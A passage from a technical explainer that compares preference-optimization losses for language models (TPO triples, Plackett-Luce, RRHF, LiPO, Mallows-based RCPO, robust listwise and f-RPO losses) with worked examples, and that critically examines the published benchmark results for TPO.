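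The two methods measure difficulty with different models, which may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Selective DPO uses copies of the model in training, and using a smaller model's ranking gave slightly worse results. The other method uses a stronger, already aligned model, and a pair that such a model can't clearly rank isn't necessarily too hard for the model in training to learn from.

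The results of Xiao and colleagues partly support both sides. Pairs made of the best and worst of hundreds of responses had the lowest training loss but were too easy, and pairs of two excellent responses were too hard. All of these studies trained on pairs, so applying their results to triples is an extrapolation.

### Triples from small and large ranked sets

In a small set, the gap between a triple's preferred and rejected responses is small, because the lowest response isn't far below the others and the preferred response is only the second-best. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the judge's errors account for half of their variance. The last column gives the chance that the rejected response is really better than the preferred one when the gap between their scores is average.

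| Responses per prompt | Rejected response | Gap below the second-best (standard deviations) | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Lowest | 1.33 | 17% |
| 4 | Third | 0.59 | 34% |
| 5 | Lowest | 1.66 | 12% |
| 5 | Fourth | 0.99 | 24% |
| 200 | Lowest | 5.16 | below 0.1% |
| 200 | 2 standard deviations below the mean | 4.41 | 0.1% |
| 200 | Worst of 5 random responses | 3.57 | 0.6% |
| 200 | At the mean | 2.41 | 4% |

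TPO's rule of rejecting the lowest response suits sets of four or five responses. The lowest response, at about −1.1, is already in the safe middle, and rejecting a higher one instead doubles the share of wrong comparisons. With five responses, a developer who wants to reduce irrelevant differences could keep the best as gold and use DCRM to choose among the six possible pairs of the other four, although the preferred response might then no longer be the second-best.

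With hundreds of responses, the lowest-scored one is a poor choice for the rejected answer, and the judge's errors no longer justify choosing it. The best response can be gold, one about two standard deviations above the mean can be preferred, and the worst of five chosen at random can be rejected. Among 200 responses, the preferred one would be about the fourth- or fifth-best. Xiao and colleagues got their highest score with 400 samples from a preferred response that far above the mean, so keeping the best response for imitation may not weaken the comparison between preferred and rejected answers.

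In TPO, the length of the rejected response affects how strongly a comparison trains the model. In the earlier example, with log-probabilities of −300 for the preferred response and −350 for the rejected one, the push on each was 0.0038. If the judge's lowest-rated response is instead a rambling 900-token answer with a log-probability of −900, the push starts at 0.000025, about 150 times weaker, and the prompt trains the model almost entirely by imitation. If the lowest-rated response breaks off after 20 tokens, with a log-probability of −20, the push is 0.0094, more than twice the original. This is another reason to inspect the rejected responses before training with TPO, by sorting them by length and reading the longest and shortest.

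## Training on the whole ranking

Some losses train on the whole ranked list at once, so a developer doesn't have to pick a gold, a preferred and a rejected response. These losses need a formula for the probability of a complete order, usually the Plackett-Luce model.

### The Plackett-Luce model

The model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. If $y_1, \dots, y_K$ are the responses in ranked order and $r$ is the score, then

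$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The term with $Z(x)$ cancels in every factor, as it does in DPO, so the implicit score $s_\theta$ can replace the reward. The loss is the negative logarithm of the resulting probability.

Suppose the model in training gives the autumn-leaves responses A, B, C and D implicit scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The three choices have these probabilities:

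1. A from all four: $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1 + e^0 + e^{-1})$ = 0.644
2. B from B, C and D: $e^1 / (e^1 + e^0 + e^{-1})$ = 0.665
3. C from C and D: $e^0 / (e^0 + e^{-1})$ = 0.731

Their product is 0.31, so the loss is 1.16. The best-against-worst pair alone has a probability of $\sigma(3)$, or 0.95, and a loss of 0.05. The higher loss on the list doesn't mean the model is doing worse, since a complete order is harder to get right than one comparison, and 0.31 is high for one of 24 possible orders. But the model can still learn from the list when it has almost nothing left to learn from the pair.

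The six pairwise orderings show where the remaining lessons are:

| Ordering | Probability under these scores | Losses that compare the two responses |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.73 | Whole ranking |
| A over C | 0.88 | Whole ranking |
| A over D | 0.95 | Whole ranking, best-against-worst pair |
| B over C | 0.73 | Whole ranking |
| B over D | 0.88 | Whole ranking, triple |
| C over D | 0.73 | Whole ranking |

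A triple leaves out five of the six pairwise comparisons in a ranking of four responses, including all three between neighbours. The model's preferences are least certain for those three, but the judge is also most likely to get them wrong.

The model assumes that the odds between two responses don't depend on what else is in the list. This assumption fails when some responses are near-copies. If a paraphrase of A with the same score joins the list, the model's probability that B comes first drops from 0.24 to 0.14, even though a judge who prefers B to A would presumably also prefer B to the paraphrase. Five samples from one language model often include near-copies.

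### All pairs, or the best against the rest

RRHF, which Zheng Yuan and five colleagues proposed in 2023, directly penalises disagreement between the ranking and the model's likelihoods, as Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) summarise it in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. It averages each response's log-probability over its length and compares every pair in the list. When a pair is in the wrong order, it adds the difference between the two averages to the loss. If the averages for A, B, C and D are −1.0, −1.1, −0.9 and −1.3, C is 0.1 higher than A and 0.2 higher than B despite ranking below both, so the ranking part of the loss is 0.3. Once the order is right, this part is zero and no longer affects training.

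Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), by Feifan Song and six colleagues, uses the Plackett-Luce calculation, which compares the best response with all the others, drops it, and repeats with the next best. RRHF and PRO also train the model to imitate the top response, so the gold role in a triple is older than TPO. TPO's loss keeps that role but replaces the ranking part with a single comparison.

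The losses differ in the push they give each response. The table gives how much the loss falls per unit increase in a response's implicit score, starting from scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. It leaves out imitation terms.

| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, A over D | +0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| TPO's preference term, B over D | 0 | +0.12 | 0 | −0.12 |
| DPO on all six pairs | +0.44 | +0.12 | −0.12 | −0.44 |
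| Plackett-Luce | +0.36 | +0.10 | −0.06 | −0.39 |

DPO on all pairs and the Plackett-Luce loss push the scores in nearly the same pattern here. They differ more at the start of training, when all implicit scores are zero. DPO on all six pairs then pushes A up by 1.5 and D down by 1.5, whereas Plackett-Luce pushes A up by 0.75 and D down by 1.08. In Plackett-Luce, the last response is a candidate in every choice and loses each time, so this ranking loss, like DPO, tends to concentrate on the worst response.

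Using more of the ranking doesn't guarantee a better model. *LiPO* (2024), a study of ranking losses for language models, found that PRO did no better than DPO on pairs. It attributes this to the Plackett-Luce loss, which enforces a complete order without regard to how far apart the judge's scores are. A softmax loss, a simpler list method, also did poorly. Softmax losses suit data such as search clicks, where most items have no positive label, but sampled responses are all plausible answers to the prompt.

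### Weighted pairs and sets of responses

LiPO's own method, LiPO-λ, comes from search engines, where a mistake at the top of the results matters more than one further down. It uses all pairs but multiplies the DPO loss of each by a weight:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

The label $\psi$ is the judge's score on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is the response's position when the model's implicit scores set the order. A pair therefore counts for more if the judge's scores are far apart and if swapping the two would change the top of the list. With the judge's scores for the autumn leaves divided by ten, the weights split like this:

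| Pair | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| A over D | 48% |
| A over C | 25% |
| B over D | 13% |
| A over B | 8% |
| B over C | 4% |
| C over D | 2% |

LiPO-λ is a compromise between training only on the best and worst responses and treating all pairs equally. It also uses the size of each score gap, which plain DPO ignores. It outperformed every baseline in the study, including DPO on pairs, so training on the whole list helped once the loss took the judge's scores into account.

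Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO), from December 2024, compares a set of good responses with a set of bad ones instead of ordering the whole list. In its basic form, the probability that the good set wins is the sum of $e^{s_\theta(y)}$ over the good responses divided by the same sum over all the responses. With A and B as the good set, this is 0.88 for the scores above. The order of A and B doesn't matter, so it does no harm if the judge swaps them, but swapping B and C puts both in the wrong set.

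As a side effect, the set loss pushes A up by 0.09 but B by only 0.03, and C down by 0.09 but D by only 0.03, because the response with the higher implicit score dominates the sum in each set. MPO also gives more weight to responses whose reward is far from the average. That makes sense for small sets, but Xiao and colleagues found that the worst of several hundred responses worked poorly as the rejected response, so the weighting could backfire in large sets.

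### Ranked-choice models

Economists have long used formulas like Plackett-Luce to describe how shoppers choose among products. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) applies such formulas to language models in a method called Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO). A judge sees a set of responses and picks the best one, or the best few in order. The developer chooses a formula for the probability of that choice and trains the model to make the observed choices likely under that formula. DPO is the special case with two responses and the Bradley-Terry formula.

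Besides Plackett-Luce, Tang and Feng use a Mallows model. It starts from one central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. Only the order of the responses counts. With a dispersion $\phi$ of 0.5, the better of two responses wins with probability $1/(1+\phi)$, or 0.67, whether the gap between them is wide or narrow. When the judge names the top two of four responses, the loss is

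$$-\log\phi(x)\,\big[\,3\,\sigma(s_B - s_A) + \sigma(s_C - s_B) + \sigma(s_D - s_B)\,\big]$$

where $s_A$ is short for $s_\theta(A)$. The comparison at the top has three times the weight of the others, and the factor $-\log\phi(x)$ is larger for prompts with clear preferences.

If the model's implicit scores contradict the judge by 5 units, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.99, while the Mallows loss gives it 0.007. The Mallows loss gives the most weight to pairs that the model scores nearly equally, and almost none to pairs whose scores strongly contradict the judge. This protects the model against wrong labels, but it also makes the model hard to correct when its own scores are badly wrong.

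Tang and Feng generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a reward model, then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, so these scores aren't comparable with those from earlier experiments:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on one pair | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
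| DPO on all pairs implied by the top two of five | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 |
| Plackett-Luce, top two of five | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Mallows on one pair | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 |
| Mallows, top two of five | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |

Identifying the best and second-best of five responses determines the order within seven of the ten possible pairs. Training with DPO on those seven pairs gave worse results on all three measures than training on a single pair, so the extra information helped only with a different loss.

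The best RCPO model beat DPO by 12.8 points on the uncorrected win rate but by only 0.7 after correction for length, which suggests that much of the 12.8-point gain comes from longer answers. SimPO scored higher than both on the corrected measure, at 44.2. On Arena-Hard, the RCPO model led DPO by 4.6 points, 3.9 of which came from switching to the Mallows loss while still training on one pair.

The results for other models are mixed. Gemma 2 9B scored 55.6 on the corrected measure with RCPO and 58.0 with DPO. Mistral 7B scored 29.6 with RCPO and 23.3 with DPO, but on Arena-Hard the two versions scored nearly the same, and SimPO beat both.

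Longer rankings didn't help much either. With five responses per prompt, the corrected win rate was 39.2 when the judge named only the best, 42.0 for the top two, 41.1 for the top three and 39.9 for the full order. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower ranks are harder to tell apart and add noise. Choosing from three responses did about as well as choosing the best of five.

RRHF scored 31.0 on the corrected measure and 25.4 on the uncorrected one, far below DPO. SLiC-HF, which trains on pairs, has the same two scores. Either one row is a copy of the other or RRHF also trained on pairs, and in both cases the comparison doesn't test RRHF on a full list.

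### Allowing for errors in the ranking

A longer list gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. In July 2026, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, proposed a Plackett-Luce loss that allows for this. They assume that an adversary can replace the observed ranking with any other one, with a probability of up to $\rho$. The loss is the worst result the adversary can achieve:

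$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{observed ranking}) + \rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}$$

Ten responses have more than three million possible rankings, so trying them all is impractical. Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking always lists the responses from the lowest implicit score to the highest, so a single sort finds it.

For A to D, the worst ranking is D, C, B, A, with a loss of 7.16. With $\rho$ at 0.1, the total is 0.9 × 1.16 + 0.1 × 7.16 = 1.76. The correction has no effect when all implicit scores are equal, because every ranking then has the same loss. It grows as the scores spread out, so it mainly keeps the model from becoming overconfident in the judge's order. For two responses and $\rho$ at 0.1, training stops widening the gap once the preferred response has a 90 per cent chance of winning, which corresponds to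 a difference of 2.2 in implicit score.

The researchers tested the loss on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, and deliberately corrupted some of the training rankings. One kind of error swapped the two adjacent responses with the closest scores, and the other moved a lower-ranked response to the top. They then compared each trained model's ranking of held-out responses with the correct ranking using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

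| Training rankings | Model | DPO on pairs | Plackett-Luce | Robust, $\rho$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
| Clean | Qwen3 8B | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in all | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in all | Qwen3 8B | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong response on top in all | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
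| Wrong response on top in all | Qwen3 8B | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

With clean rankings, training on the full list helped the larger model but not the smaller one. The larger model's gain was modest. Its score rose from 0.316 to 0.362, which means it orders about 68 per cent of pairs correctly instead of 66.

The list was most useful when every ranking had the wrong response on top. If the correct order is A, B, C, D and D moves to the top, the ranking still has A, B and C in the right order, while a pair made from its two ends, D over C, is wrong. The robust loss kept a little more of the correct order than plain Plackett-Luce, but it needs careful tuning. With $\rho$ at 0.1, it did worse in the same test.

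In a further experiment, the model in training generated its own responses and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. These are the shares that GPT-4 preferred for Qwen3 8B:

| Responses per prompt | No correction | $\rho$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 23.8% | 28.9% |

Training on four responses instead of two gave no advantage without the correction and added 1.2 points with it. The correction alone added 2.7 points to the model trained on two responses.

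### Divergences between high and low ranks

Haldar and colleagues (October 2026) change the form of the loss more radically. They build one distribution of responses that favours high ranks and another that favours low ranks, then train the model so that its implicit scores separate the two. The loss depends on the divergence used to measure the gap between the distributions, and they call this family of losses f-RPO.

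To build the two distributions from four responses, they draw a rank from first to third, with probabilities in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. The response at that rank counts as a good example. They then draw a lower rank, with a probability proportional to its distance from the first, and the response there counts as a bad example. A response in the middle can play both roles:

| Response | Share of the good examples | Share of the bad examples |
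|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| D | 0 | 0.64 |

With the total variation divergence, the loss is half the average $\sigma(s_\theta)$ of the bad examples minus half the average for the good ones. Since $\sigma$ never falls below zero, lowering a score that is already very low barely reduces the loss. This limits the influence that Cho and colleagues found the rejected response has in DPO. The version with the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence contains the term $e^{-s_\theta}$ for good examples, which rises steeply if a good response becomes less likely than it is under the frozen model.

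Haldar and colleagues prove that the best possible implicit scores keep the judge's order, as long as the higher ranks supply relatively more of the good examples. The model's probabilities also keep that order if $\beta$ is small enough for the scores to outweigh differences in the frozen model's probabilities.

They tested the method on base models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Five instruction-tuned models answered each UltraFeedback prompt, a reward model ranked the responses, and the researchers kept only rankings with clearly separated scores. They used Spearman's correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1, to measure how well each model recovered the order. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, the correlation was 0.031 before training, 0.100 after DPO on pairs, 0.113 after Plackett-Luce, 0.149 with total variation and 0.165 with reverse Kullback-Leibler. They trained every method for the same number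 of steps. If each step handles equally many examples, that favours the lists, because a list of five has more text than a pair.

Moving from pairs to a Plackett-Luce list gained 0.014, and changing the form of the loss gained several times as much. In two further comparisons, moving to the list gained 0.005 and the best new loss gained at least another 0.033.

The chat results point the same way. GPT-4.1-mini compared each trained model's answers to 805 instructions with those of its untrained base model, and preferred the trained model this often:

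| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 81.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 55.3% |
| Reverse Kullback-Leibler | 70.1% | 69.1% | 88.3% | 51.2% |
| Mallows | 58.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% | 50.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | 56.5% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 48.6% |

A base model that has had no instruction tuning is a weak opponent, and the Llama 8B model trained with Plackett-Luce didn't beat it.

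### Packing several responses behind one prompt

Training on lists takes longer than training on pairs. Tang and Feng's runs took 2.3 hours with two responses per prompt and 3.5 hours with five. Part of that time goes to repeated work, because an ordinary trainer processes the prompt again for every response. *Preference Packing* (Jaekyung Cho, 2026) avoids this by placing all the responses one after another behind a single copy of the prompt. To keep the result identical to separate processing, a mask lets each response draw on the prompt but not on the other responses, and each response's position numbers continue from the end of the prompt.

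Attention, the operation by which tokens draw on earlier ones, has a cost that grows with the square of the text's length. If the prompt has $l$ tokens, response $k$ has $m_k$ and there are $K$ responses, the ratio of packed to ordinary cost is

$$\frac{\big(l + \sum_k m_k\big)^2}{K\,\big(l + \max_k m_k\big)^2}$$

When all $K$ responses have the same length, packing reduces attention computation only if the prompt is more than $\sqrt{K}$ times as long as one response. For the eight-word prompt about autumn leaves and four responses of 300 tokens, the packed version would need nearly four times as much. The formula counts the whole attention matrix, including the blocks that the mask blanks out, so software that skips those blocks would need less computation than the formula gives.

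Cho tested the method only on pairs. On two text datasets and one with images, it reduced training time by 20 to 22 per cent and peak memory by 20 to 37 per cent at the same batch size. The abstract's figure of at least 37 per cent less time depends on using the freed memory for larger batches. The measurements do not support the conclusion's figure of up to 80 per cent less memory. On a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, packing made training 1.53 times faster, sorting examples by length made it 2.62 times faster, and doing both made it 3.22 times faster.

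Packing therefore suits long prompts with short answers, such as questions about an image or a document. Cho notes that it gives little benefit for reasoning models, whose responses are very long, and a longer list of responses makes the condition harder to meet.

### What three responses reveal about disagreement between people

All of these losses assume that every judge shares one scale of quality. When many people with different tastes do the ranking, a list can contain information that no number of pairs provides. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove this for a simple model of taste in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. In the model, each response has known features $\psi(x,y)$, such as its level of detail, and each person has a weight for each feature. The person's score for a response is the weighted sum of its features. The question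 is whether one choice from each of an unlimited number of people determines how the weights vary across the population.

Pairwise comparisons can't always reveal how people's preferences differ. Suppose half the people have weights $w$ and the other half have $-w$. In any pair, the two halves cancel out and each response wins half the time. This is true for every $w$, so the data can't distinguish a sharply divided public from an indifferent one.

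A choice from three responses can. In this invented example, a brief, a medium and a detailed answer have a detail feature of −1, 0 and 1:

| Public | Any pair | Detailed is best of three | Medium is best of three | Brief is best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares about detail | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Half have weight 2, half −2 | 50% | 44.1% | 11.7% | 44.1% |
| Half have weight 5, half −5 | 50% | 49.7% | 0.7% | 49.7% |

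The more divided the public, the fewer people choose the medium answer. Nobody has to rank all three, since naming the favourite is enough.

The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from a 2012 paper in econometrics, has several conditions:

- The score is a weighted sum of known features, and choices follow the Plackett-Luce formula.
- Extreme tastes are rare enough. Normal and uniform distributions qualify.
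- The features vary freely in every direction around zero.
- People's tastes are independent of the prompts and responses they see.

The last condition fails if people write their own prompts, as they do in Chatbot Arena. The first condition is a strong simplification for language, and the researchers list more general rewards as an open question.

Pairs can also work if each person judges many of them, but each person must judge at least as many varied pairs as there are features, which is impractical for a reward model with thousands. *Position*, a paper at a 2026 machine-learning conference, likewise argues that pooled pairs can't separate the preferences of conflicting subgroups at any sample size. A developer who needs only the average taste may be able to use a signal that is easier to collect. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people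 take to decide to measure how strongly they feel, and recovers the average weights from pairs under a similar linear model.

To use the theorem, Chidambaram and colleagues train a separate model for each type of person. Their method, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating how likely each person is to belong to each type and training each type's model on everyone's choices, weighted by those probabilities.

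They tested it on three artificial personalities that chose among short phrases. Two were exact opposites, and each simulated person made one choice. When each person chose between two phrases, the models predicted the opposite personalities' preferences correctly 52 and 55 per cent of the time, close to guessing. When each chose from three, both figures rose to 58 per cent, while accuracy for the third personality fell slightly, from 65 to 63 per cent. Three options made the problem solvable in principle, but accuracy remained well below the 71 to 77 per cent reached by models given everyone's type and plenty of data.

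A TPO triple has three ranked responses, but the loss doesn't use this theorem. Neither its preference term nor its imitation term contains the theorem's probability of choosing the gold response from the three. TPO also fits one model to everyone.

When the public is divided, as in the table's middle row, and each person ranks all three answers, the medium one comes second 77 per cent of the time. TPO then usually marks it as preferred over one of the extremes, although few people like it best, while the imitation term pulls the model equally towards the detailed and the brief answer. A developer could recover the division from the same triples by fitting a choice model that allows for several types of people. UltraFeedback would contain no such division, because GPT-4 judged every response.

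## Testing whether triples beat pairs

To compare triples with pairs, Saeidi and colleagues trained the Llama 3 8B base model on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 UltraFeedback triples. TPO used all three responses in one stage. Seven other methods, including DPO, SimPO and CPO, used the same responses in two stages, first supervised fine-tuning on the gold responses, then training on the preferred and rejected ones.

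### Results with base models

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects:

| Training examples | GSM8K: SFT | GSM8K: SFT, then DPO | GSM8K: TPO | MMLU: SFT | MMLU: SFT, then DPO | MMLU: TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 28.5 | 32.9 | 51.9 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 65.3 |
| 10,000 | 27.7 | 36.7 | 52.2 | 59.1 | 59.4 | 65.3 |
| 20,000 | 20.3 | 48.0 | 53.0 | 62.5 | 62.8 | 65.3 |
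| 40,000 | 39.2 | 45.1 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 61.8 | 64.8 |

TPO leads DPO by 19.0 points on GSM8K with 5,000 examples and by 6.1 points with 40,000. The gap narrows mostly because DPO improves, while TPO's scores hardly change. TPO's MMLU score is half a point lower with 40,000 examples than with 5,000.

The seven rival methods also score about the same, even though their loss functions differ a great deal. With 5,000 examples, they solve between 31.9 and 34.4 per cent of GSM8K and score between 58.9 and 59.4 on MMLU. They all start from the same fine-tuned model, which scores 28.5 on GSM8K and 59.0 on MMLU. The fine-tuning stage may therefore explain more of TPO's lead than the choice between pairs and triples.

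TPO's lead is smaller on chat benchmarks. With 10,000 examples, TPO scores 6.7 on MT-Bench and DPO scores 6.3. On Arena-Hard with 20,000 examples, TPO wins 5.3 per cent of its comparisons and DPO wins 2 per cent, but CPO and SLiC-HF win more, at 7.1 and 7.3 per cent. A win rate near 5 per cent on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so the benchmark can barely distinguish models this weak.

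### The missing untrained model

The results for base models don't include a score for Llama 3 8B before any fine-tuning, so a reader can't tell whether TPO improved the model or the rival methods made it worse. Figures published elsewhere help to answer this.

Before TPO or DPO training, Llama 3 8B scores 66.6 on MMLU, according to Meta. TPO's scores of 64.8 to 65.3 are slightly lower, so TPO didn't improve the model on this test. It leads DPO by six points because DPO lowered the model's score much more. Meta used its own evaluation software, which could explain TPO's gap of one or two points but probably not DPO's gap of about seven.

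A broader comparison uses the six tests of the first Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of models. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) lists them as MMLU, GSM8K, science questions (ARC), two tests of common sense (HellaSwag and Winogrande) and TruthfulQA, which measures how readily a model repeats common falsehoods. Saeidi and colleagues ran the same six with the same number of worked examples in each prompt. Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, give the averages for untrained models:

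| Model and training | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 57.3 | 56.7 | 56.3 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT then DPO | 58.5 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, TPO | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.5 | 65.3 |
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 61.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 53.6 | 52.8 | 57.1 | 56.4 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT then DPO | 54.9 | 55.0 | 59.3 | 57.6 |
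| Mistral 7B, TPO | 63.3 | 63.4 | 64.3 | 62.6 |

The two groups' scores seem comparable, since their averages for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B are 66.87 and 66.89. The match isn't conclusive, because Saeidi and colleagues took some of their figures for that model from the SimPO paper. The Mistral comparison is looser, because the untrained score is for version 0.1 of the model and the TPO runs used version 0.3.

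In these results, TPO raised Llama's average by 2.0 to 2.9 points. Fine-tuning on the gold responses lowered it by 3.2 to 6.3 points, and DPO recovered only part of that loss. With 5,000 examples, about two thirds of TPO's lead over DPO comes from DPO leaving Llama below its original average. With 20,000 or 40,000 examples, most of the lead comes from TPO raising Llama above that average.

The averages also allow a rough estimate of the untrained Llama model's GSM8K score. Its six scores add up to 375.7. If it scored 66.6 on MMLU, matched the 10,000-triple TPO model on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande (59.4, 82.0 and 77.5), and matched the fine-tuned models on TruthfulQA (43 to 47), then it scored about 43 to 47 on GSM8K. TPO's 51 to 53 per cent would be a gain of 4 to 10 points, and DPO's 32.9 per cent with 5,000 examples would be a loss of at least 10.

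Imitation doesn't have to cause such losses. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on 80,000 web texts that GPT-4 had completed, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The six-test average rose from 62.6 to 63.7, and the MT-Bench score from 5.5 to 7.0, though the same training lowered the instruction-tuned version's average by 2.0 points. The rival methods started from a model fine-tuned on 5,000 gold responses, which scored 4.5 on MT-Bench, lower than before fine-tuning. Their SFT stage may therefore have been poorly tuned.

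The learning rate is a possible cause. AdamW changes each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. TPO's learning rate peaked at 5e-7 and averaged about half that, and one pass over 5,000 triples in batches of 32 takes about 156 steps. Each parameter therefore moves by at most about 0.00004 in total, while typical parameters are around 0.01 in size. A model that changes so little can't forget much. Saeidi and colleagues list learning rates for TPO but not for the fine-tuning stage, where developers often use much higher ones.

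### Results with instruction-tuned models

For Llama 3 8B Instruct, Saeidi and colleagues trained only the TPO models. They compared these with the SimPO researchers' released models, which were trained on pairs of the best and worst responses.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | MixEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 68.7 | 67.1 | 8.1 | not given | not given |
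| DPO | 54.5 | 67.3 | 7.7 | 40.9 | 41.6 |
| SimPO | 55.6 | 66.5 | 7.7 | 35.1 | 45.0 |
| CPO | 67.8 | 66.9 | 7.9 | 35.6 | 41.3 |
| TPO | 77.2 | 65.9 | 8.2 | 42.0 | 40.4 |

The starting model's scores are available here for three benchmarks. On one of them, GSM8K, TPO scores 8.5 points higher than the starting model, while every rival scores lower than it. The test's own error is too small to explain TPO's gain. *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct*, a page from the makers of vLLM, a program for running language models, gives a standard error of 1.2 points for a similar model.

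TPO does less well in the other columns. Its MMLU score fell by 1.2 points, its lead over DPO on Arena-Hard is within the margin of error, and SimPO beats it by 4.6 points on MixEval-Hard. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the training set-up, because the SimPO researchers chose their own settings and trained with their own code.

The GSM8K gain doesn't carry over to the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, which solved 40.5 per cent of the problems before training, 40.6 after TPO and 40.3 after DPO. On Arena-Hard, however, TPO beat DPO by 26.2 to 19.9. Saeidi and colleagues also found that switching to the base model's chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's, raised TPO's GSM8K score by 2.6 points, far more than training had.

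### Figures that disagree

Saeidi and colleagues report the GSM8K scores of the instruction-tuned Llama models twice, and the rivals' scores differ:

| Model | Main results | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.5 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | 55.6 | 50.7 |
| KTO | 66.4 | 57.0 |
| TPO | 77.2 | 77.2 |

KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad. TPO's lead over DPO is therefore 22.7 or 27.4 points, depending on which scores are used for the competing methods. One set probably comes from the SimPO paper and the other from a fresh evaluation. TPO scores higher either way, but the two measurements of the same model differ by 5 to 9 points, which is as large as many of the gains in this field.

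Two results for TPO-L, the variant that averages over length, also look doubtful. For Mistral, five of the seven scores with 40,000 triples match those with 20,000 to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The six scores in that row also average 64.02, not the stated 65.80. For Llama, TPO-L with 40,000 triples has the highest six-test average of all the base-model runs, 68.3. But its Winogrande score of 84.4 is more than four points above any other Llama score in the table, and its HellaSwag score is the lowest among the base-model runs. The two scores may have been swapped, which would leave the average unchanged, but someone should rerun the tests before relying on that average.

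### Replications

A search of papers and the web up to October 2026 found no independent replication of TPO's results. The TRL code doesn't count because a co-author contributed it. Papers on new preference losses tend to compare them with DPO and its relatives rather than with TPO. For example, the baselines in *TokenRatio* (2026) include DPO and two versions of it that weigh individual tokens. Some mentions of TPO, such as the one in the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), refer to Thought Preference Optimization, a different method.

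A partial check would require no training. The model trained on 40,000 triples is public on Hugging Face as *Llama 3 8B TPO 40k*, so anyone can run it and the untrained Llama 3 8B through the six leaderboard tests on the same machine. This would supply the missing row, but it wouldn't show what a well-tuned rival could do.

### Designing a fair test

Hugging Face describes TPO's imitation term as a replacement for the separate SFT stage. To test that claim, the runs must start from the same model, use the same ranked responses, and differ in one choice at a time. Seven models would be enough for the autumn-leaves responses A to D. Their computing times follow the earlier rule of thumb.

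| Model | Cost per prompt | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | Shows whether any method gains or loses ability |
| Imitate A | 3 | Shows what imitation achieves alone |
| Imitate A, then prefer A over D with DPO | 11 | Adds a comparison (the usual recipe) |
| Imitate A, then prefer B over D with DPO | 11 | Makes the second-best response the winner |
| Imitate A and prefer B over D in one stage, with a frozen model | 11 | Merges the stages |
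| TPO | 9 | Drops the frozen model |
| Imitate A and rank A to D with a Plackett-Luce loss, without a frozen model | 12 | Uses the whole ranking |

If TPO's advantage comes from merging the stages, the scores should jump in the fifth row. If it comes from avoiding a harmful SFT stage, the untrained model should score close to TPO, and a gentler SFT stage should remove most of the gap.

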